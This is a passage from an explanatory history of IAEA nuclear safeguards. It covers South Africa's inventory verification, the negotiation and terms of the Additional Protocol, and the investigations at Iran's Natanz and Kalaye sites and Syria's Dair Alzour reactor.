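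An ordinary material balance did not help. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, called tails. Making 1 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium leaves about 217 kg of tails, if the tails still contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235. An error of 0.03 percentage points in that concentration shifts the balance by about 65 grams of uranium-235 for each kilogram of product. Over 400 kg of product, that is about 26 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity. The South Africans had considered their tails worthless and hauled them away. Inspectors trying to measure them found thousands of drums on a hillside, with cobras among them.

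Hooper's team worked instead from the plant's operating records, which covered 15 years. With hand calculators, they reconstructed how the plant had run, estimated its losses and calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could reasonably have made. Hooper says he did not know South Africa's declared figure until he had given his own. To check that the records weren't forged, the IAEA had the FBI and agencies in other countries date samples of the paper and ink, and they all reached the same result. Hooper himself had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognize the individual operators' habits and didn't think anyone could fake them.

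The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. In March 1993 the South African government then revealed that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The uranium in the vault had come from the bombs. Perricos was relieved by the announcement, because the stock was far too large to be fuel for the country's research reactor and the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself. The disclosure also shows that the test had been narrow, since South Africa's account of its material had held up while the government was still concealing what the material had been for.

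Perricos's team next checked the parts and records of each bomb, filled in the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, and took the weapons papers into the desert and burned them. South Africa had promised in writing to let inspectors go anywhere at any time and talk to anyone, and it made available the scientists who had run the enrichment plant. Hooper says the team would have had no chance without that help.

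South Africa is a poor model for dealing with a state that wants to hide something, because the method used there needed detailed records and a government that gained from being believed. The records had survived only because the South Africans had kept them longer than their own rules required. Still, the case showed that inspectors could investigate completeness. Around this time, staff in Blix's office settled on the phrase "correctness and completeness", after a long argument about whether "correctness" already implied "completeness".

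### Powers the Agency already had

The IAEA's Board had begun to respond to Iraq before North Korea submitted its declaration. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the Agency could make special inspections in states with comprehensive agreements and could seek access to additional information and locations, although it expected the Agency to use these powers rarely. The Board also asked states to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. Previously, a state normally had to send design information no later than 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a plant, by which time the building might be nearly finished. Each state had to accept the change individually, and according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), every state but Iran had done so by the end of 2002.

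A wider reform developed more slowly. In the autumn of 1991 Blix enlarged his outside advisory group on safeguards from 14 members to 20 and asked it for ideas. Its recommendations of April 1993 were very general. For instance, the group said that states should be more open but did not specify what they should disclose. The Board asked the Agency's staff to work out the technical, financial and legal details, and in December 1993 it endorsed their plan, which Hooper then managed. The staff called it Programme 93+2 because they meant to finish in two years, before the spring 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT, but the work took four years.

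Some governments told Blix that he needed no new legal powers because he could order more special inspections. Hooper disagreed, arguing that "the issue is never physical access, the issue is always information". The North Korean case supports his argument, since the Agency asked for access to the two waste sites only after it had swipe samples and satellite images to justify the request. No reading of the 1972 agreement could oblige a state to report regularly on its research laboratories or centrifuge workshops.

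Environmental sampling was different because inspectors could do it at places they already visited. Even so, its success in Iraq did not persuade the Board to adopt it, again because the work in Iraq did not count as safeguards. The programme therefore ran field trials in and around many kinds of nuclear plant, with the help of a dozen or so states. The trials tested several kinds of sample, and swipes proved better than soil or vegetation, partly because many laboratories shared the work and needed a consistent material. Any Board member could read the full results in Hooper's office, but only the Iranian and Israeli members did.

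The staff divided the proposals according to whether the Agency already had the authority to carry them out. In June 1995 Blix told the Board that he would go ahead at once with those that needed no new authority, including environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. The Board took note, which in IAEA practice amounted to consent. The remaining proposals needed a new legal agreement.

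### Negotiating the Protocol

The Agency's staff spent a year discussing drafts with governments before formal talks began in July 1996, in a committee of about 75 states. The opening session collapsed because delegations had expected to spend a week on procedure and had left their technical experts at home. A session in October went so badly that the staff doubted there would be any agreement. Hooper later learned that President Clinton had then telephoned the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and that the two had decided they wanted a deal. In January 1997 the American and German delegation heads arrived with coordinated positions, and when one raised a problem, the other proposed wording to solve it. By the end of the month the committee had a text, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

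The final protocol left out several proposals. Iraq had bought a lot of equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses, so the staff wanted states to report on a long list of such dual-use items. Western European governments objected that this would interfere with free trade inside the European Union, and they feared that the list would keep growing. Belgium and Canada fiercely resisted a smaller proposal to cover only a few materials, including tritium and beryllium. Hooper still calls the omission of dual-use goods a big hole, and the most important one to fill.

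The Protocol also does not give inspectors a right to interview people, which many of them considered their most useful power in Iraq. States said such a right would conflict with their constitutional protections against unlawful searches. Experience also suggested that the right might make little difference. Iraq was legally required to produce its scientists and stalled for years, while South Africa produced them because it had decided to cooperate.

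The Agency's leadership also told member states that the reforms would not raise its own costs, because savings on routine accountancy would pay for them. Hooper calls this a political decision and doubts anyone ever believed it.

### What a state must declare

A state must submit its initial declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and update most of it every year. The declarations cover the parts of a nuclear programme that come before, after or alongside the material in the accounts.

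The Additional Protocol requires a state to describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved. The old system would not have covered a team testing centrifuges with a harmless gas, because there was no uranium to count. The duty is strongest for work that the state funds, authorizes or controls. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing, the state must make every reasonable effort to find out and report.

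Under the Additional Protocol, a state declares the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines and ore mills. Inspectors can compare the mines' capacity with the uranium later recorded in the state's accounts, and they would ask about a mine with no apparent customer.

The state reports where companies make certain specialized items, such as centrifuge rotors, and how much they make. Nobody needs large numbers of rotors except to enrich uranium, so a workshop that made many of them without a declared plant to supply would be suspicious.

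Under the Additional Protocol, a state reports its exports of specified nuclear equipment to the IAEA every three months, and an importing state must confirm a delivery if the IAEA asks, so inspectors can compare two accounts of the same shipment. A government that wants to hide an import must rely on the exporter to omit it too, buy from a country without a Protocol, or buy goods that are not on the list.

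The state must also describe its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years and every building on each nuclear site. It must accept the IAEA's choice of inspectors more readily and give them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that it can't use paperwork to delay a visit (NTI, 2021).

All of this information still comes from the state, and a government hiding an enrichment plant is unlikely to declare the workshop that makes its rotors. But it must now tell many more lies, and keep them consistent with each other, with its trading partners' records and with overhead imagery. Baute's experience in Iraq suggests that this helps inspectors a good deal. He describes the consistency of a declaration as one of the most powerful things inspectors can test, and says they made a lot of progress by repeatedly asking Iraqi officials about contradictions in their own statements.

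### Where inspectors may go

The Protocol calls the new visits complementary access because they add to routine inspections. The IAEA may not use them to check every line of a declaration mechanically. The reasons for which it may request a visit, and the notice it must give, depend on the location.

| Place | Reason for access | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site, while inspectors are there for other work | To check that nothing undeclared is present | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases |
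| The same site at other times, or a mine or ore mill | To check that nothing undeclared is present | 24 hours |
| A declared research laboratory or equipment factory outside a nuclear site | A question or inconsistency in what the state has reported | 24 hours |
| Anywhere else in the country | The same, and only to take environmental samples there | 24 hours |

The two-hour rule addresses the problem at Tuwaitha, where inspectors saw only part of the site. Under the Protocol, inspectors who had come to count fuel could also enter a neighbouring laboratory on two hours' notice. The site's operators could lock up documents or drive away a truck in that time, but they could not remove all traces of uranium from a building.

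The IAEA's right of access is weaker outside declared sites. If the Agency names another location and the state says it cannot provide access, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency at an adjacent place or by other means. The state may also limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive technology, as long as they can still do their job. If the Agency seeks access because of an inconsistency, it must normally give the state a chance to explain it first. Baute worries when the press says the Protocol means access "anytime, anywhere", because its terms remain far from the conditions he had in Iraq.

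Inspectors on these visits may look around, measure radiation and take swipe samples. The Protocol also provides for wide-area sampling, in which stations collect air, water or soil over a large region to find plants at unknown locations. This would come closest to a general search for hidden sites, but the IAEA cannot use it until the Board has approved the technique and the arrangements for it. Even with approval, such sampling could detect a small enrichment operation from at most about 30 km away, depending on the weather, according to the Washington Institute paper. A circle of that radius covers some 2,800 square kilometres, so a country the size of France would need about 200 stations even if the circles covered it without gaps or overlaps. For the foreseeable future, then, inspectors need some other clue about where to sample.

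Commercial satellite images, which did not exist at useful resolution when states negotiated the Protocol, now supply many of those clues. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 of them in 2025 and collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about 15 images and 5 samples for each of the 191 states where it worked. The IAEA does not divide them evenly, and deciding where to concentrate has become one of the more contentious parts of safeguards.

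### Judging a whole state

Before the Protocol, the IAEA's annual conclusion about a state was that nobody had diverted its declared material. Larrimore recalls that states that had accepted the new obligations wanted something more in return, a yearly statement that they were fully in compliance. The Agency therefore created the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA must find no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. A state that receives the conclusion can move to a lighter and cheaper routine of inspections, which gives its nuclear operators a practical reason to want one.

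*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the latest figures. For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. A state can lose the conclusion without doing anything wrong. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from some declared material, though it found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

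The conclusion is a judgement, much less certain than a count of fuel assemblies. Baute says the Agency has to cover a whole state while knowing only a very small fraction of what could be relevant. "No sign of undeclared activities" is strong evidence only where inspectors have looked hard and would probably have seen something. In the 1990s Iran invited the IAEA on several tours of sites agreed in advance, then presented the absence of findings as a clean bill of health. The Washington Institute paper rightly says it was not.

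To decide where to look, IAEA analysts evaluate each state as a whole, combining its declarations with inspection results, trade data, published research, images and information from other governments. In an acquisition-path analysis, they then list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and choose the inspections most likely to reveal the steps involved.

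The state with a single declared reactor and zero material unaccounted for could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a hidden plant. It already has the fuel, so this could be quick, and inspectors would respond by checking the spent fuel often and watching for purchases of heavily shielded equipment. The state could also mine uranium and enrich it in secret. To check for that, analysts would look at mines, imports of special steel, scientific publications and unexplained industrial buildings. If the state has neither uranium deposits nor centrifuge engineers, this second path would take many years, and the Agency could reasonably spend less on it.

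Two states with identical reactors may therefore get different inspections, and some governments call this discriminatory. Russia led the criticism from about 2012. The critics feared that IAEA officials would rate countries on their political reputation or on intelligence from their rivals, and that states that had followed every rule could face extra scrutiny without knowing why. The older system had at least been predictable, since anyone who knew the type of plant and the amount of material could work out how often inspectors would come.

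The IAEA replied in a paper to its Board in August 2014. It said that it evaluates every state with a safeguards agreement in the same way, that the approach adds no legal obligations, and that differences in how it applies safeguards to states are based on objective factors. These include the type of agreement, the state's fuel cycle and technical abilities, the competence of its own nuclear accountants, and the Agency's experience of working there. Larrimore, who helped plan the change, calls this principle "differentiation without discrimination".

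That answers the charge in principle, though not entirely in practice, because one of the factors is how well a state cooperates, and officials have to judge that. The critics also had grounds for concern, since the Washington Institute paper openly recommended that the IAEA stop treating all countries alike and direct its resources to "problematic states" if its budget did not grow. But the uniform system wasn't fair either, because it weighed most heavily on law-abiding countries. Any system that searches for undeclared plants has to search harder in some places than in others, and it is reasonable to expect the Agency to be able to explain its choices.

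### A protocol that states may decline

The NPT obliges its non-nuclear members to accept comprehensive safeguards, but no comparably broad treaty obliges them to accept the Additional Protocol. A 2021 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, describes accepting it as "the sovereign decision of any State". A Protocol is legally binding once it is in force.

Most states have chosen to join the Protocol. The IAEA counted 144 with one in force at the end of June 2025. These included the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose six versions differ a good deal from the model. Guinea and Somalia followed in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 146. At the end of 2024, another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols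 with the IAEA*.

Many of the 47 states have almost no nuclear activity, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria were also among them. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency and argue that this makes them a special case. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its Protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified.

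Some governments object on principle. A speaker quoted by Hiroshima for Peace argues that nobody can ask non-nuclear states for additional commitments while the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm. Russia supports wider adoption of the Protocol but opposes making it compulsory. The complaint about disarmament is somewhat fair, since the NPT was a bargain, but it doesn't help a state that wants to know whether its neighbour has a hidden enrichment plant.

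Another gap concerns states with very little nuclear material. Since the 1970s they have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the ordinary reporting and inspection rules. The Board tightened its terms in 2005, but some states keep the old version, and the European Union notes that the IAEA cannot draw a safeguards conclusion for them. Hooper regrets that the negotiators of the 1990s did not address this gap. They avoided anything that might reopen the 1972 agreement because they feared losing the rest.

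Saudi Arabia is now the most closely watched of the states without an Additional Protocol. It recently accepted full comprehensive safeguards, and the United States plans to supply it with nuclear technology under an agreement that neither bars it from enriching uranium nor requires the Protocol. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the agreement's inspection terms "very satisfactory". Those terms allow visits at as little as two hours' notice, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* points out that they apply only at declared nuclear sites. Inspectors could reach a declared Saudi plant as fast as the Protocol would have let them reach any building at Tuwaitha, but the terms would give them no right to visit an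 undeclared plant like Tarmiya.

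## Natanz: an enrichment plant revealed in 2002

The Additional Protocol was five years old when the public first heard of Natanz, but Iran had not signed it. Iran was also the last state refusing modified Code 3.1, the rule that a state must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors in Iran therefore had roughly the same rights as in Iraq before 1991. According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA declined to bring satellite positioning equipment on its four tours at Iran's invitation because it did not want to create mistrust, so the inspectors could not be sure that their hosts had taken them to the places they had asked to see.

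### How the site came to light

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference about two secret nuclear projects. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), the group's speaker described a heavy water project near Arak and a nuclear site near the town of Natanz. He said that work at Natanz had begun two years earlier, disguised as a project to fight the spread of the desert, and that even the province's deputy governor had failed to get inside. A front company in Tehran, Kala-Electric, handled the site's business. Jafarzadeh did not mention enrichment, and Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group believed Natanz was a nuclear fuel production plant.

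The group probably gets more credit for the discovery than it deserves. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes a trade press report from December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and purchasing records. According to that report, the IAEA had received the coordinates about six months before the report appeared, which was also before the press conference. Lewis believes that someone leaked the American findings to the group, which then got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the information came from Israeli intelligence. Neither article attributes the discovery to an inspection or to a discrepancy in Iran's nuclear accounts.

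Anyone could now check the claim by buying a photograph. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a research group in Washington, used Jafarzadeh's rough directions to search a commercial archive and found an image of Natanz taken that September. It published the image in December and judged from the buildings and other sources that the site was most likely a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier and lighter isotopes begin to separate. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran acknowledged that both sites were nuclear but said its programme was entirely civilian.

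Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, added a second image, from February 2003. They measured two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 metres, and estimated that together they could hold about 50,000 centrifuges, enough for up to 250,000 separative work units of enrichment a year. Iran had announced plans for reactors that would need about 600,000 units a year, so the size of the halls supported its stated aim of making reactor fuel. But 10,000 units a year, 4 per cent of the plant's capacity, would be enough to make highly enriched uranium for three weapons. The photographs could show what kind of plant Iran was building but not whether Iran would use it for fuel or weapons.

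Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as head of the IAEA, asked Iran about the site in September 2002. Iran agreed to an October visit, which was then postponed to 21 February 2003. The main record of what followed is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a June report followed by two more under the same title in August and November. ElBaradei saw a pilot plant where Iran had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, and next to it the unfinished main plant, which Iran said would hold more than 50,000 machines. Albright and Hinderstein say that about 160 centrifuges were already running, without uranium, in a cascade, a chain in which each stage enriches the gas a little further. The IAEA's lower figure seems more reliable, since Iran was still finishing a cascade of 164 machines in October 2003.

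### Why building it in secret was not clearly a breach

The subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules attached to Iran's safeguards agreement, still contained the original Code 3.1. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives its deadline for reporting a new plant as "normally not later than 180 days before" nuclear material was due to arrive. Until then, a government could build the halls and install thousands of centrifuges without telling anyone. Iran planned to start installing centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz in early 2005, so its deadline for reporting that plant would have fallen in the second half of 2004 at the earliest.

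The pilot plant was a closer case. Iran fed gas into the first centrifuge there on 25 June 2003, so the old rule's 180-day deadline fell on 27 December 2002. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in February 2003 and sent preliminary design information in May, so by a simple count it was late even under that rule. But the word "normally" in the rule left room for argument, and the IAEA did not include the pilot plant in either of the lists of Iranian failures it published that year. Iran did not have to declare the heavy water plant at Arak or the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because the safeguards agreement did not count them as nuclear facilities.

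The clear breaches concerned uranium. In 1991 Iran imported about 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride and 800 kg of two other uranium compounds without reporting them. The supplier confirmed the sale only after repeated requests from the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* identifies China as the source of the uranium hexafluoride.

Iran admitted the import in February 2003 but argued that it had not been required to report the shipment. Its safeguards agreement required advance notice of imports above one "effective kilogram", a unit in which natural uranium counts for a ten-thousandth of its weight. The shipment came to 0.13 effective kilograms. The IAEA replied that a state must report every import of uranium in these forms, and that the threshold only determines when it must also give advance notice. The shipment contained less than 10 kg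 of uranium-235, about an eighth of a significant quantity, which was far too little for a bomb but plenty for learning how to enrich uranium.

### Dust from a workshop in Tehran

Jafarzadeh's "Kala-Electric" was the Kalaye Electric Company, which had a workshop in Tehran. Iran told the IAEA in February 2003 that the company had made centrifuge parts there, but that nobody had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye or anywhere else in the country.

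The IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take swipe samples. Iran at first refused, arguing that it had to allow such visits and sampling only if an Additional Protocol was in force. In March it let inspectors into part of the premises but kept them out of one building, saying that it was used for storage and that no keys were available. It opened the whole workshop in May, but did not allow sampling until August. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times, walls had been removed and much of the complex had been repainted. Iran said it was converting the workshop into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes could affect the accuracy of its results.

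Despite the renovation, the August samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. Inspectors had already found highly enriched particles at the Natanz pilot plant, in samples taken before Iran put any uranium into it.

At the August meeting, Iran said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. This was plausible, since used parts can carry dust from the plant where they last ran, but it contradicted Iran's earlier claim that its centrifuge programme was entirely its own work, begun in 1997 from published sources. Iran also gave a new history of the programme at the meeting, saying it had decided in 1985 to develop centrifuges, received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987 and obtained about 2,000 components from abroad.

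To test the explanation, inspectors had to compare the dust on individual parts. They had found at least three types of highly enriched particle at Natanz, and the casings there differed from one another. They asked Iran for a list of imported and domestic components, sampled both kinds, and sought help from the countries the parts might have come from. Iran delayed this work by telling inspectors in early October that it had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, when it had stored them elsewhere in Tehran. It presented them at the end of the month. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence, on balance, supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from.

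Iran was thus largely right about the highly enriched dust, although it had lied about the tests. As in North Korea, inspectors needed more evidence than particles to find out what the state had not declared. At Kalaye, some of that evidence was 1.9 kg of missing uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors had noticed in March that one of the cylinders from the 1991 shipment was lighter than declared. Iran blamed leaking valves and a storeroom that reached 55°C in summer. The IAEA's centrifuge experts also recognized the Natanz machines as an early European design and judged that Iran could not have developed them that far without testing them with uranium gas.

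In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002, enriching uranium to 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent in nature. The workshop had therefore been an enrichment facility, and Iran should have declared it even under the old Code 3.1, because nuclear material had been inside.

### What Iran admitted, and how it had balanced the books

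Iran changed its statements on several matters that year, including the Kalaye tests. The IAEA's reports show that evidence from outside the accounts came before each admission.

| Iran's earlier account | Evidence against it | What Iran then admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 kg of uranium gas had leaked away | Checks on the cylinders, and experts' assessment of the centrifuges | It had tested centrifuges with the gas |
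| The centrifuge programme began in 1997, from published sources | A recognizable European design, and enriched particles | The programme began in 1985, with foreign drawings and parts |
| Iran had never made uranium tetrafluoride, the compound it would convert into centrifuge gas | Traces of it, made from depleted uranium, in waste samples | It had made the compound in laboratory experiments |
| No laser work had involved enrichment | Public reports about a laser laboratory, then visits and questions | It had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment in 2000 |

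Iran had recorded some of the uranium used in these experiments as lost. In 1998 it told the IAEA that it had lost 45 kg of the 85 kg of uranium concentrate it had processed, but it had used some of that 45 kg to make uranium tetrafluoride. Iran had also written off nearly 7 kg of uranium dioxide that it had secretly irradiated in the Tehran Research Reactor, which was under safeguards. It dissolved 3 kg of this and extracted a small amount of plutonium.

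An accountant cannot easily detect this trick, because the books still balance when the missing material is recorded as a plausible loss. Inspectors have to ask whether that much uranium could have ended up in the waste, and then analyze the waste. At Tehran, the waste contained a compound that Iran said it had never made.

Accountancy still helped once the 1991 shipment was recorded, because inspectors could then weigh the cylinders and find that gas was missing. But no material balance would have shown the foreign drawings, the imported components or the years of testing without uranium. Inspectors relied on interviews, purchase lists and access to workshops to investigate these. Iran had no detailed technical reports of the Kalaye tests to show them, but the man who had run centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001 brought his personal notebooks.

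By November 2003 the IAEA could describe an 18-year centrifuge programme and a 12-year laser enrichment programme in Iran. It had found no evidence that this work was part of a weapons programme, but said that because Iran had hidden so much, it would need more time before it could conclude that Iran's purposes were peaceful.

### Iran under the Protocol

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in a letter of 26 February 2003, days after ElBaradei's visit. It took longer to accept the Protocol. In September the IAEA's Board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures, and called on it to suspend enrichment and sign the Protocol. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then negotiated with Tehran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran agreed in October to suspend enrichment, accept the Protocol and cooperate fully, and in return the Board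 did not report it to the Security Council. In November the Board "strongly deplored" Iran's past breaches (IAEA, 2004).

Iran signed the Protocol on 18 December 2003 and agreed to apply it provisionally until ratification. This gave inspectors wider access to places and information, but Iran had already made most of its large admissions in the preceding months. The Board's deadline and the risk of referral to the Security Council probably did more to produce those admissions than the Protocol's legal terms, which did not yet apply. Iran may also have feared an attack. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line on Iran, says that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iran's leaders thought they might be next.

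The think tank's evidence also suggests that Iran kept its most sensitive work hidden. In 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took part of an archive on the nuclear programme. American and British intelligence officials consider the archive genuine. According to the think tank, the documents show that by 2003 Iran had designed a nuclear weapon and planned to make five warheads, and that it then split the work into a secret part and an open part it could explain as civilian. If so, Iran was hiding weapons work even during its most cooperative period with the IAEA. Computer studies and weapon designs involve no nuclear material, and the IAEA has limited authority to investigate such work.

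The arrangement lasted just over two years. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, and in September the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In January 2006 Iran said it would restart centrifuge research at Natanz. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol that month. Iran had never ratified the Protocol and, according to the Congressional Research Service, had no international legal obligation to keep applying it. ElBaradei reported in 2008 that without the access the Protocol provided, the IAEA could make no progress in checking whether Iran had undeclared material or activities.

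### What early reporting changes

If Jafarzadeh had the dates right, construction at Natanz began in about 2000. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to send the IAEA preliminary design information by then. For the main plant, this would have been at least four years earlier than the old rule required.

The change matters most when somebody outside the country finds the site. In 2002 Iran could say, with some justification, that it had meant to report its unfinished halls later. If the modified rule had applied, the secret construction would itself have been a violation as soon as the IAEA established what the building was for. Inspectors would not have had to prove that any uranium had moved, which at Kalaye took them eight months of swipe sampling, interviews and changing stories. They could also have raised the matter while the halls were still empty, before Iran could enrich anything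 in them.

Early reporting does not help anyone find a hidden plant. A government that intends to conceal one can ignore the rule, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it decided to build. In March 2007, Iran announced that it would return to the 180-day rule. Its safeguards agreement requires both sides to consent to changes in the subsidiary arrangements, so the Congressional Research Service considers the announcement inconsistent with Iran's obligations.

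In 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser said that withholding design information was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements but difficult to call, in itself, a breach of the safeguards agreement. Iran later relied on its 2007 announcement to defend its silence about Fordow, a second enrichment plant it had been building in secret.

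## Fordow and Dair Alzour: sites found by intelligence agencies

On 6 September 2007, six months after Iran announced its return to the 180-day rule, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large, plain building in the desert of eastern Syria. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, after the province, while American officials called it al-Kibar, after the nearest town. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its one small research reactor, but nobody had told them about this building.

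### Photographs from inside the building

The United States published its evidence on 24 April 2008 in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials said that North Korean nuclear specialists had probably begun working with Syria in 1997, though American analysts noticed this only in 2001. By 2003 the analysts thought the work was probably nuclear, and by 2005 they knew which part of Syria to search. They then found the building in satellite images.

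From above, analysts could not tell what the building at Dair Alzour was, because they could see no heavy electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system of the kind a reactor needs. The Syrians had put thin walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, so its outline no longer resembled that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. They had also run the water pipes up a canyon to an underground tank.

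Several dozen photographs taken on the ground settled the question in the spring of 2007. Some showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel, and others tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged as at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the building in the satellite images. The officials refused to say which country's intelligence service had obtained the ground photographs.

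The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They also believed that Syria wanted it for weapons, because it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, but they had low confidence in this and had not found the other parts of a weapons programme. Reporters asked where the fuel would come from and where Syria would extract the plutonium. The officials could not give an answer about the fuel, and one agreed that the project "makes no sense" without a reprocessing plant.

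As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. The IAEA later estimated the Syrian reactor's power at 25 megawatts or more, so 300 days at full power would have yielded about 7 kg of plutonium, just short of a significant quantity.

### Ten months late

American officials were sure about the reactor months before the bombing, but they did not share the evidence with the IAEA until 2008. They said they had feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. Meanwhile, the Syrians removed equipment under tarpaulins, blew up what was left on 10 October 2007, buried the debris and put up a new building on top. The Arms Control Association notes that inspectors arrived in June 2008, nearly ten months after the bombing.

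The main account of the investigation is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Swipe samples from June 2008 contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israel's missiles. The IAEA considered this unlikely, given the particles' shape and location, but could not say where they had come from. Their presence was hard to explain because, according to the American briefing, Israel had struck before anyone loaded fuel into the reactor. Equipment or clothing could have carried dust from a place where people handled uranium, but in 2008 the inspectors knew of no such place connected with the site.

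Syria said the pumps at the site supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away. But before the bombing, nothing connected the pumps to that plant. One pipe ran from the river to the building, and another ran back to the river further downstream. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant. The pumps could have carried away 25 megawatts of heat, far more than a missile building would need.

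Syria's atomic energy agency had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), a think tank, attributes this finding to intelligence from member states, particularly the United States. That is mostly right, but the IAEA also did much checking itself. It measured the building in commercial satellite images, bought a radar image taken just after the attack and compared that image with pictures from two governments. It was more guarded about the American photographs of the reactor vessel, which it called "not inconsistent" with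 its own estimate of the dimensions.

The Agency's caution was sensible. Governments choose which pictures to hand over, and only a few years earlier the United States had gone to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In Syria the Agency could test the allegation against evidence no foreign government controlled, such as the pipes and the dust, but only at a site Syria had already cleared. In its report, the Agency regretted that the information had come late and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

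In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Syria kept refusing access to three related locations, arguing that they were military. The IAEA replied that comprehensive agreements do not exempt military sites, but it did not demand a special inspection. FDD counts only two in the Agency's history up to 2019, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. A formal demand might well have failed, as it had in North Korea.

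Inspectors made much faster progress at the research reactor Syria had declared. In 2008 and 2009 they found uranium particles there that did not match Syria's reported inventory. Syria blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples contradicted both explanations. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound made with uranium from a plant at Homs. Inspectors sampled the Homs plant in April 2011 and found nothing that contradicted the new account. The report that described Dair Alzour as "very likely" a reactor also closed this case, returning the matter to routine inspection.

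### What Syria has now settled

The Dair Alzour investigation was stalled until 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples in its last months. One of the three related locations contained processed uranium particles, some typical of a plant that converts ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government wrote to the IAEA about another undeclared site on 17 July 2026.

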